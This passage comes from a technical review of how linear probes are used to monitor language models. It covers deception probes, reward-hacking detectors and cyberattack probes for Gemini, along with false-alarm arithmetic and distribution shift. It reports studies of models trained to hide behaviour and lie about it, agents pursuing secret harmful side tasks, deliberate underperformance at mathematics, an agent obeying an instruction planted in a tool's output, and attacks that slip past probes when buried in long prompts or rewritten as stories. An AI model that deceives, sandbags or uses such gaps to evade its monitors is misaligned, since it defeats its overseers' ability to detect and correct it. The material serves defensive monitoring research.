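where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this usually removes too little. A new probe trained on the altered hidden states recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. To see how, suppose a model stores a value *y* twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy. The model's behaviour will change if it was using the first copy and stay the same if it was using the second, so neither outcome shows whether it needed *y*.

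Jiang's examples are small models trained to keep track of simple quantities, such as whether a string of digits has contained an odd number of ones. In a pretrained model called Mamba, deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.02%, but deleting directions until no linear probe worked eliminated almost all of it. Across the two pretrained models in the main comparison, this full removal reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while random removal of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. A property was easiest to read several layers after the layer where deleting a direction did the most damage. Full removal eliminates only what a linear probe can find, so a nonlinear copy might survive.

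These results affect how to read *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), an experiment on Minerva-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The experimenters trained a linear probe to distinguish true from false premises, and its accuracy peaked at 77%. They then deleted the probe's direction while the model answered 25 prompts that it had been answering falsely. This restored the true answer on none of them, while deleting a different direction, associated with the false answer's token, restored it on 11. The paper concludes that the probe had found a genuine representation, but one that did not cause the false answers.

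The experiment shows that deleting the probe's direction was a poor way to correct the model. It is less clear whether the model ignores the information, because the experiment removed only one direction and another copy might have remained. The probe was also only about 61% accurate in the layers where the deletion took place. Training a new probe after the deletion would help show whether the information was still there.

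A model may also use information even when a probe for it scores low. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and give their answer from one special token. In the middle layers, the object tokens affected the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count from those tokens accurately, but changing the tokens had no effect, apparently because the model no longer passed their content to the answer token. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch in a truth probe. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features, then deleted groups of features. The features best aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that influenced the model's behaviour.

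### Predicting the hidden state from known properties

A probe's accuracy also fails to show how large a part a property plays in the hidden state. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this with an Encoding Probe, which works in the opposite direction. It takes a set of known properties, such as the word, its grammatical role and the speaker's identity, and uses linear regression to predict the hidden state from them. The error measure is the unexplained variance:

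UV = (sum of squared prediction errors) / (total squared variation of the hidden states)

An error of 0 means perfect prediction, and an error of 1 means the regression does no better than always predicting the average. Shen and colleagues then leave out one property, fit the regression again and record how much the error rises. These increases are in the same units for every property, unlike the accuracies of ordinary probes.

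In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes at their best layers identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, averaged over classes. In the Encoding Probe, however, sound-related properties contribute more to the hidden states than speaker identity does. In a version of the model fine-tuned to recognise speakers, the last layers encode almost nothing but the speaker. Leaving speaker identity out of the Encoding Probe raises the unexplained variance in those layers to nearly 1, while leaving out the speech sounds makes hardly any difference. Yet an ordinary probe can still identify the sounds from these layers better than chance.

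The same procedure helps with correlated properties. Suppose a hidden state encodes only which word is present. A part-of-speech probe would still do well, because the word usually determines its part of speech. In an Encoding Probe that uses both properties, leaving out the word would increase the error, but leaving out the part of speech would not. If two properties overlap heavily, leaving out only one understates their joint contribution, so Shen and colleagues also leave out both together.

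Shen and colleagues applied this method to BERT and wav2vec2, using fastText vectors to represent the words. Leaving out the grammatical properties increased the error even when the word vectors remained, and leaving out the word vectors increased it more. They conclude that the models encode grammar beyond what the words alone explain. The method is observational, so it can't show that the models use either kind of information.

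The size of each contribution also depends on how the researcher describes the property. The word vectors have 100 entries. In a test on wav2vec2, compressing them to 25 entries kept only about 57% of their measured contribution, and compressing them to 10 kept 29%. Part of the words' lead over grammar therefore comes from the longer description. The word vectors also control only partly for the words themselves. A linear classifier can predict the part of speech from them with only 62.8% accuracy, although most words have little ambiguity, so some of the contribution credited to grammar may be information about the words that the vectors don't supply.

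## Why is a high test score not enough for reliable monitoring?

A monitor only has to raise the right alarms, whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads. A probe that scores well on a test may still fail at this. Tests often contain about as many positive examples as negative ones, but the cases a monitor looks for are usually rare. Real messages may also differ from those in the test.

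### Rare cases and false alarms

Suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If a service receives a million messages and 1,000 of them are harmful, the probe will raise 950 true alarms and 49,950 false ones (5% of 999,000). Someone who reviews the alarms will read about 53 harmless messages for every harmful one.

For half of the alarms to be right, there would have to be as many true alarms as false ones. With 950 true alarms, this requires a false positive rate of 950/999,000, or about 0.1%. In general, if a share *p* of all messages is harmful, then

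share of alarms that are right = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When *p* is small, the result depends mostly on the false positive rate. Catching every harmful message instead of 95% would add only 50 true alarms, while reducing the false positive rate from 5% to 4% would remove 9,990 false ones.

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the probe then misses more harmful messages. If the scores of each class follow a bell curve and both curves have the same spread, the probe in the example has an AUC of 0.99. Yet at the threshold where half of its alarms are correct, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 0.05%, the probe misses half of the harmful messages.

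Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that probes with high test scores can still miss many of the cases they are meant to detect. A probe that detects high-stakes messages had an AUC of 0.945 but caught only 50% of them at a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate below 5%. Another, which predicts whether a model will refuse a request, had an AUC of 0.934 and caught 72% of refusals. Gao chose cautious thresholds, so the actual false positive rates were about 1% and 2%, and looser thresholds would have caught more.

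A third test involved an agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks. An attacker had planted an instruction in the output of one tool, and the probes predicted whether the agent would obey it. The agent attempted each case ten times. One probe had an AUC of 0.922 across individual attempts, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. The sample is small and falls short of the 40 such cases Gao had required in advance, so the result is better evidence that a probe with a high AUC can be useless as an alarm than of how often this happens.

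False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, in ten checks and about 64% in twenty. Errors within one task are probably correlated, which would lower these figures, but an operator still needs to know whether a quoted rate applies to a message, a step or a whole task.

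Even measuring a very low false positive rate takes a lot of data. Gao gives the smallest number of independent harmless examples that can certify a threshold with 95% confidence:

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

where α is the highest acceptable false positive rate. A 5% limit requires 59 examples, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. In a fourth test, Gao had only 23 independent harmless examples and could not certify a threshold even for a 10% limit, although the probe had an AUC of 0.874.

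### How new kinds of text change the scores

All these calculations assume that the probe is used on the same kind of text it was tested on. Distribution shift, a difference between a probe's training data and the data it is later used on, can make this assumption false in two ways.

One reason is that the probe may rely on a cue that no longer accompanies the property. Training gives weight to any direction that helps separate the two classes, even if it is unrelated to the property. The truth probe that relied on whether two places belong together failed on negated statements for this reason. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem with writing style. With standard training, deception probes had an AUC of 0.759 in a robustness test on a model with 4 billion parameters, and 0.485 on one with 27 billion. After training on more varied styles, the AUCs were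 0.979 and 0.983 on styles that were not in the training data. The larger model's hidden states already contained the information, but the original training data did not require the probe to use it.

The second problem is that the threshold may stop working even if the probe still ranks the texts correctly. Suppose a new kind of text, such as a different language, adds the same vector Δ to every hidden state. The score becomes

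w · (h + Δ) + b = (w · h + b) + w · Δ

so every score changes by the same amount, *w* · Δ, which changes the error rates but not the AUC. Take the probe with an AUC of 0.99, set so that half of its alarms are right. If all scores rise by half a standard deviation, its false positive rate goes from 0.05% to 0.26%. It now raises about 2,600 false alarms per million messages instead of 500, and only about one alarm in five is right. If all scores fall by the same amount, it catches 31% of the harmful messages instead of 50%.

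*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a probe's threshold so that 10% of positions in a general collection of text exceeded it. The rate stayed at about 10% on new text from the same collection, but it was 3.8% on answers full of numbers and 12.7% on chat instructions. The text had no labels, so these rates count all alarms, not just false ones. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) raises the same concern about detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, because developers often set the threshold on curated harmless prompts that can differ substantially from what real users write.

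### Deception probes

Deception is a demanding test of transfer, because researchers have few natural examples of it and usually have to instruct a model to lie. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe on pairs of such instructions. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe the method and tested it at the UK's AI Security Institute:

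1. Take a factual statement and leave out its last five words.
2. Present it to the model once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to deceive.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two cases apart from the hidden states of the last five remaining tokens.
4. To score a new answer, average the probe's scores over its tokens.
5. Set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary answers.

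Because the statement is the same in both cases, the probe has to detect the effect of the instruction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary answers instead of from each answer's average score. With the corrected threshold, the detection rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

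The correction changed the threshold but left the probe the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that the choice of threshold was highly unstable, and that small changes, such as reading another layer, could greatly alter how much deception the probe caught. This is a serious weakness in a monitor, because the operator has to choose a threshold before knowing which answers are deceptive.

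These probes may also be detecting something other than deception. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), they often flag harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive, so they may partly be separating creative writing from factual writing. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, the probes detected an instruction to deceive almost perfectly, whether or not the model's answer was deceptive. Such a probe might miss a model that deceives without being told to.

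Cooney and colleagues tested that possibility. They fine-tuned models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. One, for example, assumed the user was female and adapted its answers accordingly, but claimed not to know the user's gender. The models' written reasoning showed that they were aware of what they were denying. The table compares two probes on these models and on ordinary models instructed to lie. The first is the Goldowsky-Dill probe, and the second reads the hidden state where the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?" Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of honest answers the probe doesn't flag), so 0.5 is chance.

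| Probe | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill method | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up question | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

On trained lies, the first probe still ranks answers noticeably better than chance, but its decisions are almost useless when the threshold is set on ordinary answers. Part of the problem comes from the kind of lie rather than the training. When Cooney and colleagues only instructed an ordinary model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, the first probe's AUC was just 0.68. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also notes that detectors often fail to transfer between types of lie, particularly when the conversation does not reveal the lie.

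More varied training data may help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) assembled 163,016 conversations in 28 groups. Half of the conversations contain a statement the model should know is false, either because earlier text contradicts it or because the truth is common knowledge. Most end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no answer. To score a new conversation, they insert a similar question, score the conversation once with "Yes" and once with "No", and subtract one score from the other. If the conversation's style adds the same amount to both scores, the subtraction removes that amount, which addresses one cause of threshold drift.

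In tests, the probes monitored agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. The best probe had an AUC of 0.987 in the SHADE-Arena environments and 0.980 in the BashArena environments. The best language-model monitors that read the agents' actions without their reasoning had AUCs of 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the agent had begun its side task than a monitor based on the large language model Kimi K3 did.

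A simple linear probe did nearly as well as more elaborate ones on most of the larger models, but not on Kimi K3. There, an average of linear probes from several layers had an AUC of 0.89, while two designs that combine many tokens and layers reached 0.98.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on the models that Cooney and colleagues had fine-tuned, plus one of their own. The AUC of their most flexible probe was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately does badly at mathematics. This suggests that the earlier failures were not a fixed limit. But asking the model whether it had been truthful, and comparing how likely it was to answer "yes" or "no", worked about as well. The median AUC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

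These results don't yet establish a reliable alarm. The researchers set the thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on the test data, so the detection rates don't include any loss from threshold drift. The 1% rate also applies to each step, so an honest task of 50 steps would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. On the long BashArena tasks, the researchers had to ask specifically whether the agent had worked towards "a hidden side task", because vaguer questions caused false positives. That question fits the test exactly, but real misbehaviour may take a form nobody thought to ask about. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use.

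### Reward-hacking monitors

Developers also want to detect reward hacking, where a model gets a high score on a task without doing what the developers intended, for example by finding the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grading program. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for this behaviour. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

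Researchers found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference of means on simple, artificial examples of code. To check what the direction represented, they looked for the internet texts that scored highest along it. One was about computers that manufacturers design to be fast only during speed tests, and another was about an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither text is a programming task, which suggests that the direction represents something more general than a pattern in the code examples. But examining the highest-scoring texts reveals little about errors near the threshold, where a monitor makes most of its mistakes.

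Goodfire claims that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. This count is broad because it includes runs in which a model recognises that it is being tested or reasons about hidden checks.

Reward hacking is so common in these benchmarks that false alarms make up only a small share of a good probe's alarms. If half of all runs involve reward hacking, a probe that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs is right in 95% of its alarms. But even a monitor that flagged every run would be right half the time. If only one run in a thousand involved reward hacking, fewer than 2% of the same probe's alarms would be right. The false positive rate on honest runs therefore matters most for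 use outside such benchmarks.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the monitor is used for. Goodfire suggests pausing a suspicious training run or repairing the task that encouraged the hack. A mistaken pause wastes some of the developer's time, which is easier to accept than refusing a customer's legitimate request.

### What long inputs did to probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes have to work on customers' requests. Many harmless requests look like requests for help with an attack, because people who defend computer systems ask about the same weaknesses as people who attack them.

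The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on both short and long ones. To make a long attack, they placed a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of harmless computer code. Their long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the table below, the first two columns of figures show the share of attacks missed, and the last two show the share of harmless prompts flagged.

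| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

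The ordinary linear probe misses almost every long attack because the harmful tokens barely affect the average token score. Suppose the 500 tokens of a harmful request each score 4 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 600 tokens, the average is 3.17, well above a threshold of 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.997.

Using the highest moving average instead of the overall average fixes this but causes false alarms on long harmless prompts, because a longer prompt has more places where the score might be high by chance. This version flags 13.55% of long harmless prompts and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. One of the more elaborate designs flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts.

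An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but if a prompt contains enough harmless tokens, the harmful ones can still get too little weight. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments first passes each hidden state through a small neural network, so it is not a linear probe. It then calculates weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. The researchers also trained an attention probe on long prompts. It missed only 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long harmless prompts, but training cost 22 times as much.

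Shifts other than length also caused errors. The selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories to avoid detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger and more expensive monitor, did better but was still far from reliable, missing 13.51% and 20.65% respectively.

The selected probe's false positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary prompts would still be too high for it to serve as an alarm on its own. If a million requests included 1,000 short attacks and the rest were ordinary prompts, the probe would catch about 914 of the attacks and raise nearly 7,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in nine would be correct.

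### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

One way to reduce false alarms is to have a larger model check the cases where the probe is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues do this with two thresholds. Their system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and sends the rest to a language model. When it sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that such a combination can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving in cost is better established than the gain in accuracy.

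The probe from the first example, which produced fewer than 2% true alarms, becomes useful in this role. Suppose it passes every message it flags to a larger model, which also catches 95% of harmful messages but wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones:

| Stage | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged by the probe | 950 | 49,950 |
| Also flagged by the larger model | about 903 | about 500 |

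About 64% of the final alarms are right, and the larger model processes only 5% of the messages. Half of the alarms would still be right if the larger model's false positive rate were as high as 1.8%, while the probe on its own would need a rate of 0.1% to achieve the same result.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the two stages make independent errors. A harmless message that resembles an attack may trigger a false alarm in both the probe and the larger model. If the larger model wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless messages it received instead of 1%, there would be about 5,000 false alarms, and only 15% of all alarms would be correct. An operator should therefore test the second stage on the messages that the first stage passes on, not on ordinary traffic.

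For a probe in the first stage, the true positive rate matters more than the false positive rate. False positives lead to extra computation, but no later stage can catch an attack that the probe misses. Catching more attacks quickly increases the computation needed, though. If the scores follow the same bell curves as before, catching 99% of harmful messages instead of 95% means passing on about 17% of all messages instead of 5%. The upper threshold, if there is one, still has to meet the strict standard for an unassisted alarm, because no later stage checks the messages that score above it.

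The second stage can use the monitored model itself instead of a separate one. At OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested a method that combines probing with asking the model in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They gave a version of GPT-4o a text, asked a question such as whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on the hidden states after the question. These probes were more accurate than ordinary ones, especially when there were few labelled examples or the test texts differed from the training texts. The method requires an additional run of the model, so it would suit a few doubtful cases better than all traffic.

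Adding a second stage doesn't solve distribution shift in the first. If the ordinary linear probe scores a long attack below the lower threshold, the attack never reaches the larger model. The first-stage probe therefore needs a high true positive rate on every kind of input an attacker might choose, including very long ones.

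## What limits accuracy apart from superposition?

The ordinary linear probe for Gemini missed almost every long attack until the researchers changed how it combined its token scores. The hidden states already contained the signal, so superposition cannot explain that failure. A probe can also be inaccurate for other reasons that need different remedies, such as wrong labels, too few training texts, a property the model has not computed, or classes that no flat boundary separates.

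### Wrong or disputed labels

Wrong test labels limit the accuracy that even a perfect probe can reach, as the grammar dataset CoLA showed. If someone flips a share ε of the labels at random and the probe's true accuracy is *a*, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

With 10% of the labels flipped, a perfect probe scores 90%, and one that is really 95% accurate scores 86%.

If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, a perfect probe's AUC falls to 0.90 when the two classes are equally common, and much further when positive examples are rare. For example, if 10 of 1,000 texts are positive, flipping 10% of the labels in each class leaves 108 texts labeled positive, of which only 9 are truly positive. If the probe ranks texts of the same class in random order, its AUC is then 0.54, barely above chance.

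A probe can learn the right direction from training labels with random errors. If the classes are of equal size and a fraction ε of the labels is flipped at random, the expected difference of means shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε but keeps its direction. The probe can still get a low score if the test labels are noisy too. Kantamneni and colleagues separated these effects by flipping up to half of the training labels and leaving the test labels unchanged. Systematic errors are harder to notice. If annotators mark every tweet with a certain swear word as hateful, the probe learns their rule and scores well on test labels that follow it.

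One way to find wrong labels is to read the texts for which the probe most confidently predicts a different label. In CoLA, Kantamneni and colleagues found that these texts included "Rub the cloth on the baby torn" and "Susan hopes herself to sleep", both labelled grammatical. The probe's predictions matched the majority vote of three language models about as often as the original labels did, so a mismatch between the probe and a label is weak evidence that the probe is wrong.

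Some researchers remove disputed cases in advance. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10 and report its confidence in the rating, then dropped texts with stakes of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. Removing these texts raises the highest score a probe can reach, but the results then apply only to clear cases, and a deployed monitor also has to handle unclear ones.

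Kramár and colleagues suspect labelling errors in their cyberattack data. They tested 16 classifiers, including three Gemini models, and all of them missed at least 8% of the short attacks. Even a probe that flagged 44% of long harmless prompts missed 8.35% of the short attacks. Wrong labels would explain why such different classifiers all missed at least 8%, although some attacks may be hard to tell from questions about defence.

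### Information the model has not computed

A probe cannot read a result that the model has not computed. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked language models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. GPT-2 answered 8 of 49 correctly, about as many as expected from guessing, although its hidden states represent the days of the week in an orderly way. GPT-2 probably never computes the answer, so a probe for it would have to learn the arithmetic from the probe's own training examples.

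The model may also compute the property, or move it to the probed token, only in a later layer. Engels and colleagues swapped hidden states between runs and found that the starting day reaches the final token at layers 15 to 17. A probe on the final token at layer 10 should therefore detect little about the day, though a probe on the word "Monday" would detect it easily.

The best layer to probe can differ from one property to another. Researchers often choose a single layer for convenience, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for all 113 of their datasets. McKenzie and colleagues used cross-validation to pick layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. A layer that is best on average may be a poor choice for a particular property, which may partly explain some of the low scores in the 113-dataset survey.

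Sometimes the text doesn't contain the information a probe is trained to predict. For example, whether a headline ran on the front page depends on what else happened that day, so even a perfect reader would often guess wrong from the headline alone.

A useful control is to train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. If the probe does no better on the trained model, it is probably relying on the words alone. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) trained probes to predict the labels of simple synthetic stories from the hidden states of a model with 35 million parameters. With random weights, the probes reached only about 40% of their relative accuracy on the trained model, so training had made the labels much easier to read. With the attention blocks disabled, they kept 50% to 80%.

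### The wrong token

A text has many hidden states, and a probe has to turn them into one score. For a text with *T* tokens, the common methods are:

- **Last token:** w · h_T
- **Mean:** the average of w · h_t over all tokens
- **Maximum:** the highest w · h_t of any token
- **Attention:** Σ a_t (v · h_t), where a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

The attention probe learns both *v*, which scores the tokens, and *q*, which weights the scores.

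*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the token scores, while *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) averages the hidden states. For a linear probe with fixed weights, the two methods give the same result, because the weighted sum of an average is the average of the weighted sums. Taking the maximum of each entry of the hidden state across tokens can produce a vector that matches none of the tokens, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method works poorly.

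The following invented scores show how the best method depends on where the evidence is.

| Text | Token scores | Last | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property present, one telling word | 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Property present, evidence spread out | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Property absent, one misleading word | −1, 3, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −0.2 | 3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the mean classifies all three texts correctly. Using the last token misses the first text, and using the maximum ranks the third above the second. But in a much longer text, the mean would dilute the telling word, as it did in the long prompts for Gemini. An attention probe reduces this dilution but doesn't remove it. If *q* · *h* is 3 for the telling word and 0 for the others, the word gets 83% of the weight in the five-token text but 4% in a text of 500 tokens.

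McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining information across tokens on the same layer. Using only the last token consistently worked poorly, probably because judging the stakes requires the whole conversation. Attention, averaging, and a method that gives high-scoring tokens more weight worked best, with only small differences between them. Taking the maximum worked nearly as well on a medical dataset, where a few specific words may be enough to judge the stakes.

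Elsewhere, probes that read only the last token do well. On the 46 datasets for which Kantamneni and colleagues list separate results, the attention probe has a higher AUC than the last-token probe on 18 and a lower one on 21. Its AUC is more than 0.05 higher on only four datasets and at most 0.031 lower, in recognising singers. *ReLope* (2026) also found the last token to be the best fixed position for predicting whether a model that reads text and images will answer correctly.

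Comparing the maximum over tokens with the last token is fair only if each method has a probe trained for it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026), the maximum was worse than the last token in every case. But the probe's direction came from last tokens, so the result shows that this direction transfers badly to other tokens, not that the maximum is a bad method.

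### Too few training examples

Suppose each hidden state has 4,000 entries and there are 200 labelled texts. A linear probe that outputs exactly 1 for every positive text and −1 for every negative one must satisfy 200 equations in 4,000 unknown weights. Unless some hidden states are linear combinations of others, infinitely many sets of weights do so. This is true even if the labels are random, so perfect accuracy on the training texts is no evidence that the probe has found the property.

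A simple model shows how much this can cost. Let the centre of each class lie a distance *m* from the midpoint between them, and let every entry of the hidden state vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. For a difference-of-means probe trained on *n* texts, half of them positive,

test accuracy ≈ Φ(m² / √(m² + d/n))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The term *d*/*n* is the error in the estimated direction, which accumulates over all *d* entries. With *d* = 4,000 and *m* = 2, the accuracy is:

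| Training texts | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 97% |
| Unlimited | 98% |

The property is equally easy to read in every row, and only the number of labels differs. Real hidden states vary more along some directions than others, so a real probe can need a quite different number of labels.

Small datasets also make it hard to choose between methods. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on as few as two texts, and at the smallest sizes several methods had a perfect validation AUC, so it couldn't be used to pick the one that would do best on new texts. Simpler probes have an advantage when data is limited. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging over tokens worked best with little data, while the attention probe needed more examples before it performed best.

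The kind of training example can matter more than the number. McKenzie and colleagues started with a probe trained on synthetic conversations and improved it by adding just 32 examples from the sources used for testing. So few examples probably helped by reducing the mismatch between the training and test texts, rather than by solving a general shortage of data.

### Properties with no flat boundary

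Some properties cannot be separated with one weighted sum, however many examples there are. The standard case is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries. The first is 1 if the two places in a statement belong together, and the second is 1 if the statement contains "not".

| Statement | Hidden state | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 0) | yes |
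| Paris is in Japan | (0, 0) | no |
| Paris is not in France | (1, 1) | no |
| Paris is not in Japan | (0, 1) | yes |

To classify the two true statements correctly, a linear probe needs *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* to be positive, so their sum, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, must also be positive. But the two false statements require *b* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* to be negative, and these have the same sum, so no weights can meet both requirements. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four statements correctly, and its AUC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights.

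A small neural network can solve the problem by computing ReLU(h₁ + h₂) − 2 ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), where ReLU(*x*) is *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 for the true statements and 0 for the false ones. A later layer of the language model can also make the problem solvable by a linear probe. If that layer adds a third entry that is 1 only when both conditions hold, a probe with weights (1, 1, −2) separates true from false statements perfectly. The same property can therefore be linearly accessible at one layer and not at another.

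Engels and colleagues found a more elaborate shape in real models. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie in order around a circle. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day α has the position

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

One coordinate is not enough to identify the day of the week, since the cosine, for example, is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. But two weighted sums, one for the cosine and one for the sine, give a different pair of numbers for each day. Engels and colleagues built their probe this way, after compressing the hidden states to five numbers to avoid overfitting. Two weighted sums are enough because the circle of days lies in a plane within the space of hidden states, and a point's coordinates in a plane are weighted sums. Only the last step, from the two coordinates to the day, is non-linear. Engels and colleagues therefore regard the representation as linear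 but not one-dimensional.

A yes-or-no probe for one day needs only one weighted sum. The cosine of the angle from Monday is 1 for Monday itself and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. A single line can also separate the weekend from the weekdays, because Saturday and Sunday are next to each other on the circle. But no single line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, so a linear probe for whether a class meets on those three days could fail if the model stored the day only in this plane. Other directions in the hidden state may also distinguish the days.

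Engels and colleagues showed that the models use the circle. When they replaced a day's position on it with another day's and set everything else to its average, the effect in early layers was almost as large as that of replacing the entire hidden state. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the positions between days also have a meaning, such as the time of day. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. The model represents the time mainly along a separate direction, almost at right angles to the plane of the circle. Trying to read the hour from the circle would therefore give poor results, although the hour is easy to read elsewhere in the same hidden state.

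### What a more flexible probe can reveal

If a neural network beats a linear probe on the same hidden states, a flat boundary may not be able to separate the states that have the property from those that don't. But flexible probes often differ from linear ones in other ways too, so the shape of the boundary may not explain the whole gap. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the linear probe that averages over tokens had a weighted error of 6.18%, the attention probe 3.53%, and the best probe trained only on short prompts 2.50%. They trained each design from 100 random starting points, and choosing the best start typically reduced the error by only 0.3 percentage points, so luck in training explains little of the difference between probes.

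The largest gap was on known jailbreaks, of which the averaging probe missed 70.48% and the attention probe 2.40%. The attention probe also passes each hidden state through a neural network, but most of the signal was linearly readable and was obscured by averaging over tokens. When the linear probe used the highest moving average instead, with the same weights, it missed only 2.95% and had a similar false positive rate on ordinary short prompts.

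The lack of a gain doesn't prove that a flat boundary is enough, because the network may have had too few training texts to learn a better one.

A more accurate probe does not necessarily find a better direction for changing the model's behaviour. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect combinations of colour and shape. Averaging probes were less accurate than attention probes, at 73% to 89% on test data, but their directions steered the models better than those of attention probes without extra regularisation.

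### Finding the cause

Several causes can limit accuracy at once, so it makes sense to start with the checks that don't require a new probe. All choices should be based on validation data, with a separate test set kept for the final result.

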